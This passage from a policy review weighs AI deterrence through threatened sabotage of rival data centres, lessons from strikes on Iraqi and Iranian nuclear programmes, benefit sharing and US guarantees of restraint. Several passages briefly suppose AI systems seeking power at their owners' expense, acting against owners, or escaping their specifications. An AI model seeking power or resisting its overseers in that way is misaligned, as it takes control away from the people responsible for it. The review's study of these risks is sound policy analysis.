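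Hendrycks and colleagues also consider large AI projects easy to sabotage. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are already vulnerable in this way and only have to recognise it. Their ladder of possible attacks has five steps.

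| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

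Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would make missile strikes less necessary, and placing data centres far from cities would save lives if strikes happened anyway. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to last long enough for states to develop verification, and do not propose it as a permanent arrangement.

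### How certain the threat must be

The threat can deter only if the rival's project is visible, both sides know what would trigger an attack, the attack would succeed, its effect would last, and the attacker could bear the retaliation. If each of these five conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about one time in three.

That estimate of the chance of sabotage needed to deter a state may be too low. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. In the minimal model, a successful breakout was worth 10 and complying was worth 2. If sabotage also leaves the state with 2, the state loses nothing by attempting a breakout, and only certain sabotage would deter it. If the attack also destroys equipment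 and leaves the state with 0, the required chance of sabotage is (10 − 2)/(10 − 0), or 80 percent. It falls to 50 percent only if the state ends up at −6, which would take damage well beyond the loss of the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a state that presses on. Defending its project would use up the state's money and time, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja would also reserve the most severe threats for the most dangerous methods, to give a determined rival a reason to choose safer ones. This answers the objection that MAIM is useless without perfect deterrence, but it involves carrying out a series of attacks rather than only threatening them, so the risks of error and retaliation matter more.

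### Seeing the project

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that governments would often misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data are harder to see and may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories, each with several sites.

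A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might notice a new model design too late. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because real bids would be rare. Suppose a rival has a one in twenty chance of starting a bid in a given year, and that spies recognise 80 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. The numbers are invented, but they show why an alarm is a weak basis for a missile strike.

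Spying may also make things worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the methods behind it, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. AI Frontiers adds that each side might strike early because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They see the threat of sabotage as a reason for states to accept inspections, since an open project is less likely to provoke a mistaken attack. They are right that any such race would be dangerous, but a government that has promised to attack has more to lose from a false alarm than one that has promised to negotiate. A state will accept inspections under threat only if it is confident that they will protect it. Iran concluded that they would not and refused them while the United States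 threatened to attack again.

### Knowing where the line is

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no trigger for retaliation as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear weapon. A state can advance in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. This tactic, which they call salami slicing, suits an AI developer because each new model is only somewhat better than the last.

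Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. They think this would clearly justify an attack. Another critic, David Abecassis, warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are of months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

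They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because a rival may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The comparison is also imperfect, because everyone would recognise a nationwide blackout as an attack, whereas developers automate research gradually and as part of ordinary business. A company could keep a few people to approve its AI systems' decisions and say that the research was not fully autonomous.

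Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, a threshold for sabotage would be hard to set, but states would also have less reason to attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, the reason to attack is strong and there may be little time to recognise it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. A standoff that slowed both countries would prolong that period.

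### Whether an attack would work

Hendrycks and Khoja have good grounds for calling today's projects vulnerable. The sites are large and give off a lot of heat, many companies protect their information poorly, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Training is also unpredictable enough that a developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck when a hacker had in fact corrupted the data.

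Stopping one training run is much easier than stopping a country's AI development. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can move its work elsewhere after an attack, spread it over several sites or rebuild. An attacker unsure of success might hesitate to start, and the developer would know this.

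In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect security to improve as the stakes rise, partly because developers can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems. They note that even in active wars, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. If hacking and insider sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state could no longer attack a rival's project to signal displeasure without risking war.

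MAIM therefore works only if both countries leave their projects exposed to sabotage. This conflicts with the need to protect model weights, because Chinese or American spies who can enter a laboratory to sabotage it can also steal from it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the intelligence services of a great power. They think protection that strong would take years, drive away foreign researchers and look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

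### What survives an attack

An attack on a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but not copies of the weights held elsewhere, published methods or what the staff have learned. Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, so they can resume from the last copy after a failure if that copy was stored somewhere safe.

Suppose a site with 30,000 H100s is halfway through a training run of 10^26 operations when a missile destroys it. The remaining half would have taken a little over a month and a half. If the developer has a recent copy of the model and can find 10,000 similar chips, the rest of the run takes just under five months, so the attack delays the developer by about three months. If no other chips are available, the delay lasts as long as it takes to buy or build more. An attack on Chinese data centres might cause a longer delay than the same attack on American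 ones, because China cannot freely replace the chips.

Quiet corruption of a training run may waste more time than open destruction, because the developer does not know it needs to start again. But once staff find the problem, they can go back to a copy saved before the sabotage. To remove a finished model, a saboteur would have to find and corrupt every copy.

Stealing model weights is on the ladder because it narrows the gap between the two states. But it also gives the dangerous model to a second owner, which does not prevent misuse or loss of control and may make both more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow progress for a time but could hardly stop it, because algorithms and chips would continue to improve. Eventually a developer might pass today's frontier without a large data centre, leaving a saboteur with no obvious target.

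### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes often enough to give some evidence of how long the effect lasts and how the target reacts.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq, before it started operating. It is unclear how much time the strike gained. Defenders of the strike count it as a success because Iraq had no bomb ten years later, but French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium from the reactor.

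The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, partly from Iraqi sources, that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which it could hide more easily than a reactor. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his testimony, but inspectors did find a large hidden programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

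Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators' screens showed normal readings. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged that Stuxnet had probably broken them. American officials privately estimated that the whole sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence for such a delay weak, because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the same period. By late 2013, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

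Even by the officials' estimate, Stuxnet gained less than the 2015 agreement, which removed most of those machines. The worm also spread to computers around the world, and security researchers took it apart and published how it worked. This kind of sabotage works only until the victim discovers the method.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. A leaked early assessment by the US military's intelligence agency estimated that this had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years. Iran responded by shutting out inspectors, and in September 2025 the Washington Post reported that satellite images showed faster construction at an underground site near Natanz. The IAEA has seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants, so the evidence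 that Iran concealed its work is stronger than the evidence that it sped it up. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months after the first strikes, which suggests that they thought the delay was too short.

| Attack | Estimated delay | How the target reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Disputed | Began a larger, secret enrichment programme |
| Stuxnet, about 2009 to 2010 | From almost none to two years | Replaced the centrifuges and added many more |
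| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | From a few months to two years | Ended inspections and hid more of its work |

Three attacks on two countries are too few to establish a rule, and Iraq and Iran might have expanded or concealed their programmes anyway. But if attacks do lead states to hide their projects, that would be especially damaging to MAIM, since each attack would make the next project harder to detect. A year's delay may matter more in AI than in enrichment because the field moves so fast, but an AI developer can restore its weights within hours, whereas Iran had to manufacture new centrifuges.

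### Retaliation

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when others attacked them. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025, and then a limited salvo at an American base in Qatar. The United States and China could do each other far more harm.

Wildeford and Delaney think a state might be able to deter threats to sabotage its AI projects. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, including a cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance through AI to a risk of nuclear war now. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation and concealing the state of its projects, although Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky.

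Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, because a state disrupts its rival's project before the rival can use it. That describes their proposal fairly, but the objection stands because the state whose data centre is attacked can still retaliate. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is an aggressive act, and that governments will accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the danger. But most governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Until that changes, the attacker would look like the aggressor to its own allies as well as to the target.

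Secret attacks carry less risk of retaliation because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the prospect of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody can trace the attacks. That is plausible for a developer who expects sabotage from several governments, but a government that attacks in secret cannot easily tell its rival which activity to stop.

### How much there is to fear from a rival's success

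A government would risk war over an AI project only if it expected to lose more by letting the project succeed. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to enable any state to inflict such a loss on a nuclear-armed rival. The state would need either the ability to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence against them.

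Either would require thousands of untested steps to work together on the first attempt. An operation with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent likely to succeed, would have only a 37 percent chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, choose locations at random, isolate its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. Fearon observes that North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its weapons make an invasion too dangerous. By the same reasoning, a country that became much richer through AI could not safely conquer China or the United States.

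If leaders accepted Fearon's argument, the main motive for sabotage would be much weaker. But Fearon allows that AI could help a state seize disputed territory, and a Chinese or American leader might consider Taiwan worth a great risk. He also takes no position on AI systems that act against their owners, so leaders could accept his argument and still fear an accident. The argument gives little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons, such as the United Arab Emirates. Mueller adds, in the same volume, that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack.

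Deterrence might itself affect the risk of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states in a long standoff would build AI systems to watch, outwit and restrain a powerful enemy. Training for such work may reward a system for seeking power, and the system could later seek power at its owners' expense. But a standoff would also give researchers more time to make AI safe, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which effect is larger. They add that states would train AI to serve their own interests even without a standoff, so the extra risk may be modest.

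### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller considers what a state that fears sabotage can do. It can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or give the rival a reason not to attack. Strategists call these denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial includes air defences, stronger cybersecurity, hidden facilities and spare capacity. Its main disadvantage is that the defender has to spend money before any attack and protect many targets, while the attacker needs only one weak point. A cyberattack may also cost so little that a rival will try it even with a small chance of success. Denial can extend to destroying the rival's means of attack before it uses them, but this could start the war the defender wanted to avoid.

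Punishment can be cheaper because the United States and China already have the necessary forces. The threat is credible against a large missile attack but less so against minor or deniable sabotage. Retaliating in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy the leader's. Mueller mentions that a state could make its threat more credible by placing possible targets near civilians, which would make an attack more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend remote sites, so that sabotage remains possible without mass casualties.

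A country could reassure its rivals by sharing technology, opening its facilities or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also warns that a country racing hard for AGI will have trouble persuading anyone that it means no harm.

These approaches can undermine one another. A state cannot fully protect its data centres while leaving them open to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and better methods of tracing cyberattacks, since neither threatens anyone else much. China might also not want to sabotage American projects. It could let American companies bear the cost of reaching AGI first, then copy the results and use them faster. In that case, a threat of sabotage would add little to deterrence,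 and destroying the leader's project would deprive the follower of something to copy.

### Absorbing a rival's progress

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI instead of threatening to destroy it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new military uses of AI, so that a rival would gain less from attacking American projects or reaching AGI first. The proposal is inspired by the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable as each side grew confident that it could survive a first strike and retaliate.

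Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Better intelligence would reduce surprises, while stronger infrastructure and disaster planning would limit the damage from terrorists or malfunctioning AI. Mazarr puts resilience at the centre because he considers promises between the two governments too weak on their own.

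Unlike MAIM, resilience would not require the United States to know exactly how close China was to superintelligence, agree on a red line or carry out an attack that might fail. But it would not slow frontier development. Frelinger and Mueller explicitly do not try to change the pace of progress, and Mazarr's plan calls for continued investment. Spare capacity and dispersed data centres would also make later sabotage or monitoring harder. Resilience is therefore a good substitute for MAIM only if the greatest danger is a war over AI rather than the technology itself.

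There is little direct evidence about which course officials would choose in a crisis. RAND has run a series of exercises called The Day After AGI, whose format is described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing a scenario that is both an immediate threat to American security and a sign of much more powerful AI to come. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. Those priorities fit Rideout better than MAIM. But people who have just faced an emergency at home will naturally ask for better defences, and they might choose differently if they learned that a rival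 was a few weeks from superintelligence.

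## Promised benefits and security guarantees

A state that stopped frontier development would immediately give up income, influence and perhaps safety, while most of what it received in return would come later. It would have to judge how much an offer was worth and whether the government making it would still honour it in ten years. Both questions apply to benefits, such as chips or money, and to security guarantees.

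### Resources, access and money

The literature on benefit sharing covers most possible rewards, though much of it deals with growth in poorer countries rather than bargains between rivals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three forms of sharing: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. In a bargain over restraint, it also matters whether the giver can withdraw the benefit after a violation and whether the benefit spreads frontier AI capabilities. The report does not rate the options on these two points, but its discussion supports the following judgments.

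| Benefit | What the recipient gains | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread frontier ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its own computing power | No, only future deliveries | Yes, in large enough numbers |
| Cloud computing | Computing power without owning hardware | Yes | Only if the provider permits large training runs |
| Training methods and expertise | The ability to build its own models | No | Yes |
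| Use of a model over the internet | The model's answers | Yes | Somewhat, through distillation |
| Model weights | A model of its own | No | Yes |
| Money | Whatever it chooses to buy | No, only future payments | Only if it can buy chips and expertise |

Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power is of limited use to a country without the data and engineers to exploit it. This is a drawback for a development programme, but it could help a bargain over restraint, because a government could supply plenty of cloud computing for running existing models while withholding the methods for building new ones.

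The United States could also adjust the access to models that it offers. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests offering models one to three generations behind its best, models for a single field such as healthcare, or models that run at reduced speed. Because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely, older models would be an attractive reward only if developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

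*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for a US-led partnership of allies to share a model. People in member states could send requests to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state. Inspectors would have to make sure that the licensed organisation did not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous uses, as nuclear inspectors check that power plants do not divert uranium. A local copy would be harder for Washington to switch off, so it would be worth more to the recipient but riskier to provide. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that publishing the weights removes control altogether.

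Money is the most flexible benefit. It could come from taxes on AI profits, or from a public fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached an extraordinary level, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies give up little by making such a promise early, but keeping it later means giving up a lot of money. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it reportedly planned to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments are not much more reliable, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

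The giver wants to be able to withdraw a benefit that the recipient wants to depend on. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can cut it off, and recommends binding access rights. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could let another come to depend on its models, then threaten to withdraw them over an unrelated dispute. Justen suggests agreeing in advance on the consequences of a violation and having an international body check compliance. If the giver could withdraw a benefit only after that body had confirmed a violation, the recipient would have less reason to fear unrelated demands, but a cheating state would also have more time before losing the benefit.

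### Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition of states. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home and cooperate to keep high-risk systems from outsiders. Those that profited most from frontier AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, while export controls would stop non-members from undercutting them.

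A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave with the chips and weights it had received, which would make cheating harder to deter. Expulsion is therefore a stronger penalty if members mainly receive cloud computing, online access and regular payments.

The scheme relies on the United States and its allies controlling the chip supply. O'Keefe concedes that it would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out of the scheme. It also works best if private companies do most frontier work, because a government that develops frontier AI would have to enforce the rules against itself.

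*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe offers benefits partly in exchange for accepting controls, whereas the framework makes controls part of benefit sharing itself. Governments that suspect rich countries of trying to keep them behind, such as India's, might find the second approach easier to accept. But *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), by Wiaterek and Snoeij, who also worked on the framework, stresses that rivalry between Washington and Beijing strongly affects who receives AI's benefits.

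Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a state to abandon a major AI programme. The state might need a share of power, such as a veto over how the United States deploys its most advanced models. If it received only benefits and Washington later broke the agreement, it would have given up its programme for little in return. But a veto helps only if the United States respects it, so power sharing still depends on a binding US commitment.

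### Promises to defend and promises not to dominate

A state that forgoes frontier AI may want a positive guarantee, a promise of help from a stronger state. Justen's list of possible benefits includes American protection in wartime, in extreme cases under the nuclear umbrella, and defensive technology such as better cyber defenses. A rival of the United States would instead want a negative guarantee, a promise that Washington will not use superior AI against it.

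A growing American lead in AI could make a promise to defend Taiwan more believable but a promise not to dominate China less believable. Protectors usually stay out of a war they promised to fight because they expect it to do them too much harm, and a larger lead would reduce the risk to American forces. The same lead could make it easier for the United States to act against China, and a dominant state may break a promise of restraint when acting becomes too easy.

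### How a government could bind itself

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make the second promise credible. They imagine that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning that it can get its way in every field indefinitely. They are unsure whether this is possible, but a rival might attack first if it feared this outcome. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten a country's survival.

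In Patell and Guest's model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first signals good intentions, which may cost it something. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signaling cost, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

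| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Can it deter trampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the loss is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems follow rules | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No |
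| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the assets are worth at least as much as the gain |

Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its promise and exploiting its rival, and let m be the size of the cost attached to the promise. The government bears a tied-hands cost only if it breaks the promise. It then gets V − m for breaking the promise and 0 for keeping it, so it keeps the promise when m is at least V. The same condition holds for a reducible cost. The government bears a sunk or installment cost either way, so it gets V − m for breaking the promise and −m for keeping it, and m doesn't affect its choice.

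In an ordinary crisis, a country that incurs a sunk cost, such as mobilising its troops, shows that it cares enough about the dispute to bear that cost. But an aggressive government on its way to a decisive advantage has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, because it expects to dominate its rival once it has that advantage. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept, so the rival cannot tell from the cost which kind of government it faces.

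### One pledge and two obstacles

A US president could publicly promise that the United States will never use AI to threaten another state's survival. Breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation, which gives the government a reason to keep it. A record of keeping similar promises would make this one more convincing.

The first obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value through damage to its reputation if it broke the pledge, and would gain only 5 by trampling a rival today, because the rival could still hit back. It would then keep the pledge. With a decisive advantage, however, the gain might rise to 100. The loss might also shrink, since other countries punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate, and a dominant United States would need their cooperation less. American voters might not object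 to breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something, because ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than prospering with willing partners, but probably not enough to make the pledge credible on its own.

The second obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. The president may be sincere, but the next one may not be, and power may change the ambitions of people already in office. If p is the chance that a restrained government has become aggressive by the time it gains the advantage, a rival that trusts it today prefers peace only if

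p ≤ (cost of a preventive war to the rival) / (cost of being trampled).

If war would mean a loss of 10 for the rival and being trampled a loss of 100, it can accept at most a 10 percent chance of being trampled. Greater harm to reputation from breaking a promise helps with the first obstacle, while the second calls for commitments that outlast the people who made them.

Both obstacles are most serious when the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think rivals will be much less certain, so weaker assurances might prevent a war. Under an extension of their condition, a rival that sees only a one in four chance of the United States gaining the advantage can tolerate up to a 40 percent chance that the government will turn aggressive.

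But Patell and Guest ask what would stop a rival from starting a war, which is easier than persuading it to abandon its own AI programme. A state considering a limit on its programme can carry on instead, and this may harm it far less than war would. If carrying on, including all the dangers, would harm the rival by only 3 on the same scale, it would accept at most a 3 percent chance of betrayal by a United States that was certain to become dominant. A guarantee strong enough to prevent war may therefore be far too weak to persuade a rival to limit its programme.

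### Making the pledge harder to break

Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would make breaking a pledge more politically damaging at home. The wording would matter, because one 2014 bill covered only combat operations that lasted or were expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might be over sooner. Existing law also lets the president delay telling the intelligence committees about some covert operations. A law that closed these gaps would bind later presidents unless Congress repealed it.

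Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and allowing more oversight of secret weapons programmes. Regular diplomacy would let rivals see whether American aims were changing. One risk of these steps is that rivals might read new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that Washington expected to have such weapons soon.

Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave. That would slow an attempt to misuse the systems. However, training does not reliably make a system follow such a document, and officials could order a new version.

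Placing valuable assets in escrow with an independent party would create a reducible cost, which a state recovers over time by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. With money, the United States might wait until the agreed date for its return and then break its promise. But a dominant United States might not value the chips enough to keep its promise, or it might take them back by force.

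#### Removing the option

The strongest commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling impossible or very difficult. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or systems that would refuse to use those abilities even if the government ordered them to. Nobody yet knows how to make refusal fully reliable. A system without obvious military skills could still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

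Rivals would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed, so a foreclosure guarantee needs much of the same monitoring as an agreed limit on development.

Weapons could also have built-in limits. An "active shield" could fire only in response to an attack, but someone might fool its sensors. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its location. Rivals would still worry if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons.

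Another proposal is a mechanism that would automatically lock or damage important American assets, such as military data centres, after a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this with the UN sanctions on Iran, which could return automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue their suspension. They consider such mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control today.

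### What three different states would need

Patell and Guest discuss America's adversaries in general, and most benefit-sharing proposals concern coalitions or poorer countries. Justen briefly considers offers to China and Taiwan. The packages for the three cases below are inferences from this work, and none of these researchers has proposed them in this form.

#### China

China would mainly want assurance against American dominance, but stopping frontier development while the United States continued would make that dominance more likely. Washington would then be promising restraint in the situation where Patell and Guest find such promises hardest to believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what recourse other states would have if the only party still controlling AI development broke an agreement to share its benefits, and China would probably have very little.

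A limit on both the United States and China would be more convincing because it would keep either from gaining a decisive advantage in the first place. Public pledges and legal restrictions could support this limit but not replace it. Money would add little, since China is rich and the United States could freeze payments or shares that it controlled. Access to chips would be worth more to China, but it would also help China advance faster if it broke the limit.

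Justen suggests reversible steps, such as letting China halt a programme without dismantling it. China's ability to restart would protect it against American cheating, and the United States would keep the same protection. As in Gan's model, however, the ability to restart would grow during a pause unless both countries also stopped adding computing power, and a freeze on new data centres would be expensive for both.

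China might also ask for a say in how the world manages AI resources. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference also published, calls for international coordination on computing power, data, algorithms and chips. Such joint management would be closer to Justen's power sharing than to aid, though the paper is not a Chinese negotiating position.

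#### A Gulf state

The United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia would give up much less than China by promising not to train frontier models. Both want income from AI and dependable access to it, but they are so rich that cash would be a weak inducement. A long-term supply of chips for running models would be more useful, under a contract that let the United States stop deliveries only for specified violations. Either state could then earn money by serving customers in the region while accepting a limit on training runs.

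The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends continuing data centre partnerships with both countries, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking America in computing power. It also recommends helping partners obtain useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing of their own. This advice supports an American lead rather than a general slowdown, since American companies could use the new data centres to train larger models.

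American chips in the Gulf would also give the host some leverage, as in Patell and Guest's escrow proposal. If Washington cut off access to models without cause, the host could interrupt American companies' use of the data centres. This leverage is limited because the Gulf states need later generations of chips and American help against Iran. Protection from Iran could be part of the bargain, but the United States has its own reasons to provide it and might not withdraw it over a forbidden training run. Joining an American-led group also brings diplomatic benefits. Israel and Qatar joined one such framework within 48 hours in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

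#### Taiwan

Taiwan would contribute to an agreement by restricting or registering the chips that other countries need. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Other countries therefore have an economic reason to prevent a war over the island, in addition to any political reason. It is uncertain how much this protects Taiwan, because its chip factories also make it more valuable to control.

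Limiting frontier AI could weaken this protection by reducing demand for advanced chips, and moving production to safer countries could weaken it too. Taiwan would want something in return for accepting either. Justen suggests offering it more American protection and financial benefits to secure the supply of chips and stronger export controls against competitors. Guaranteed orders for permitted uses, such as running existing models, would preserve Taiwan's income and foreign interest in the island. Inspectors stationed at its factories could increase that interest if Washington and Beijing both relied on them to verify an agreement.

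A promise to defend Taiwan would be the most valuable benefit but also the hardest to combine with assurances to China. A new defence treaty, to replace the one Washington ended, could lead Beijing to reject the whole agreement. The pledge to respect Chinese sovereignty could also conflict with defending Taiwan. Patell and Guest cite the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 as an earlier American pledge of this kind, but Washington also acknowledged in it the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Beijing could argue that using AI to defend the island violated Chinese sovereignty. The pledge would therefore have to be explicit about whether the United States could help Taiwan defend itself.

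### Whether guarantees reward a threat to race

Justen acknowledges that if countries expect large benefits for slowing down, they may speed up first to gain bargaining power. A state that had never tried to build frontier AI would get less than one that had threatened to. Phillips gave some support to this concern when he argued that nuclear proliferation can strengthen a great power's commitments to its allies. Patell and Guest add that a rival might take advantage of the United States' ability to make binding promises by demanding more of them. They leave open how Washington could limit its commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

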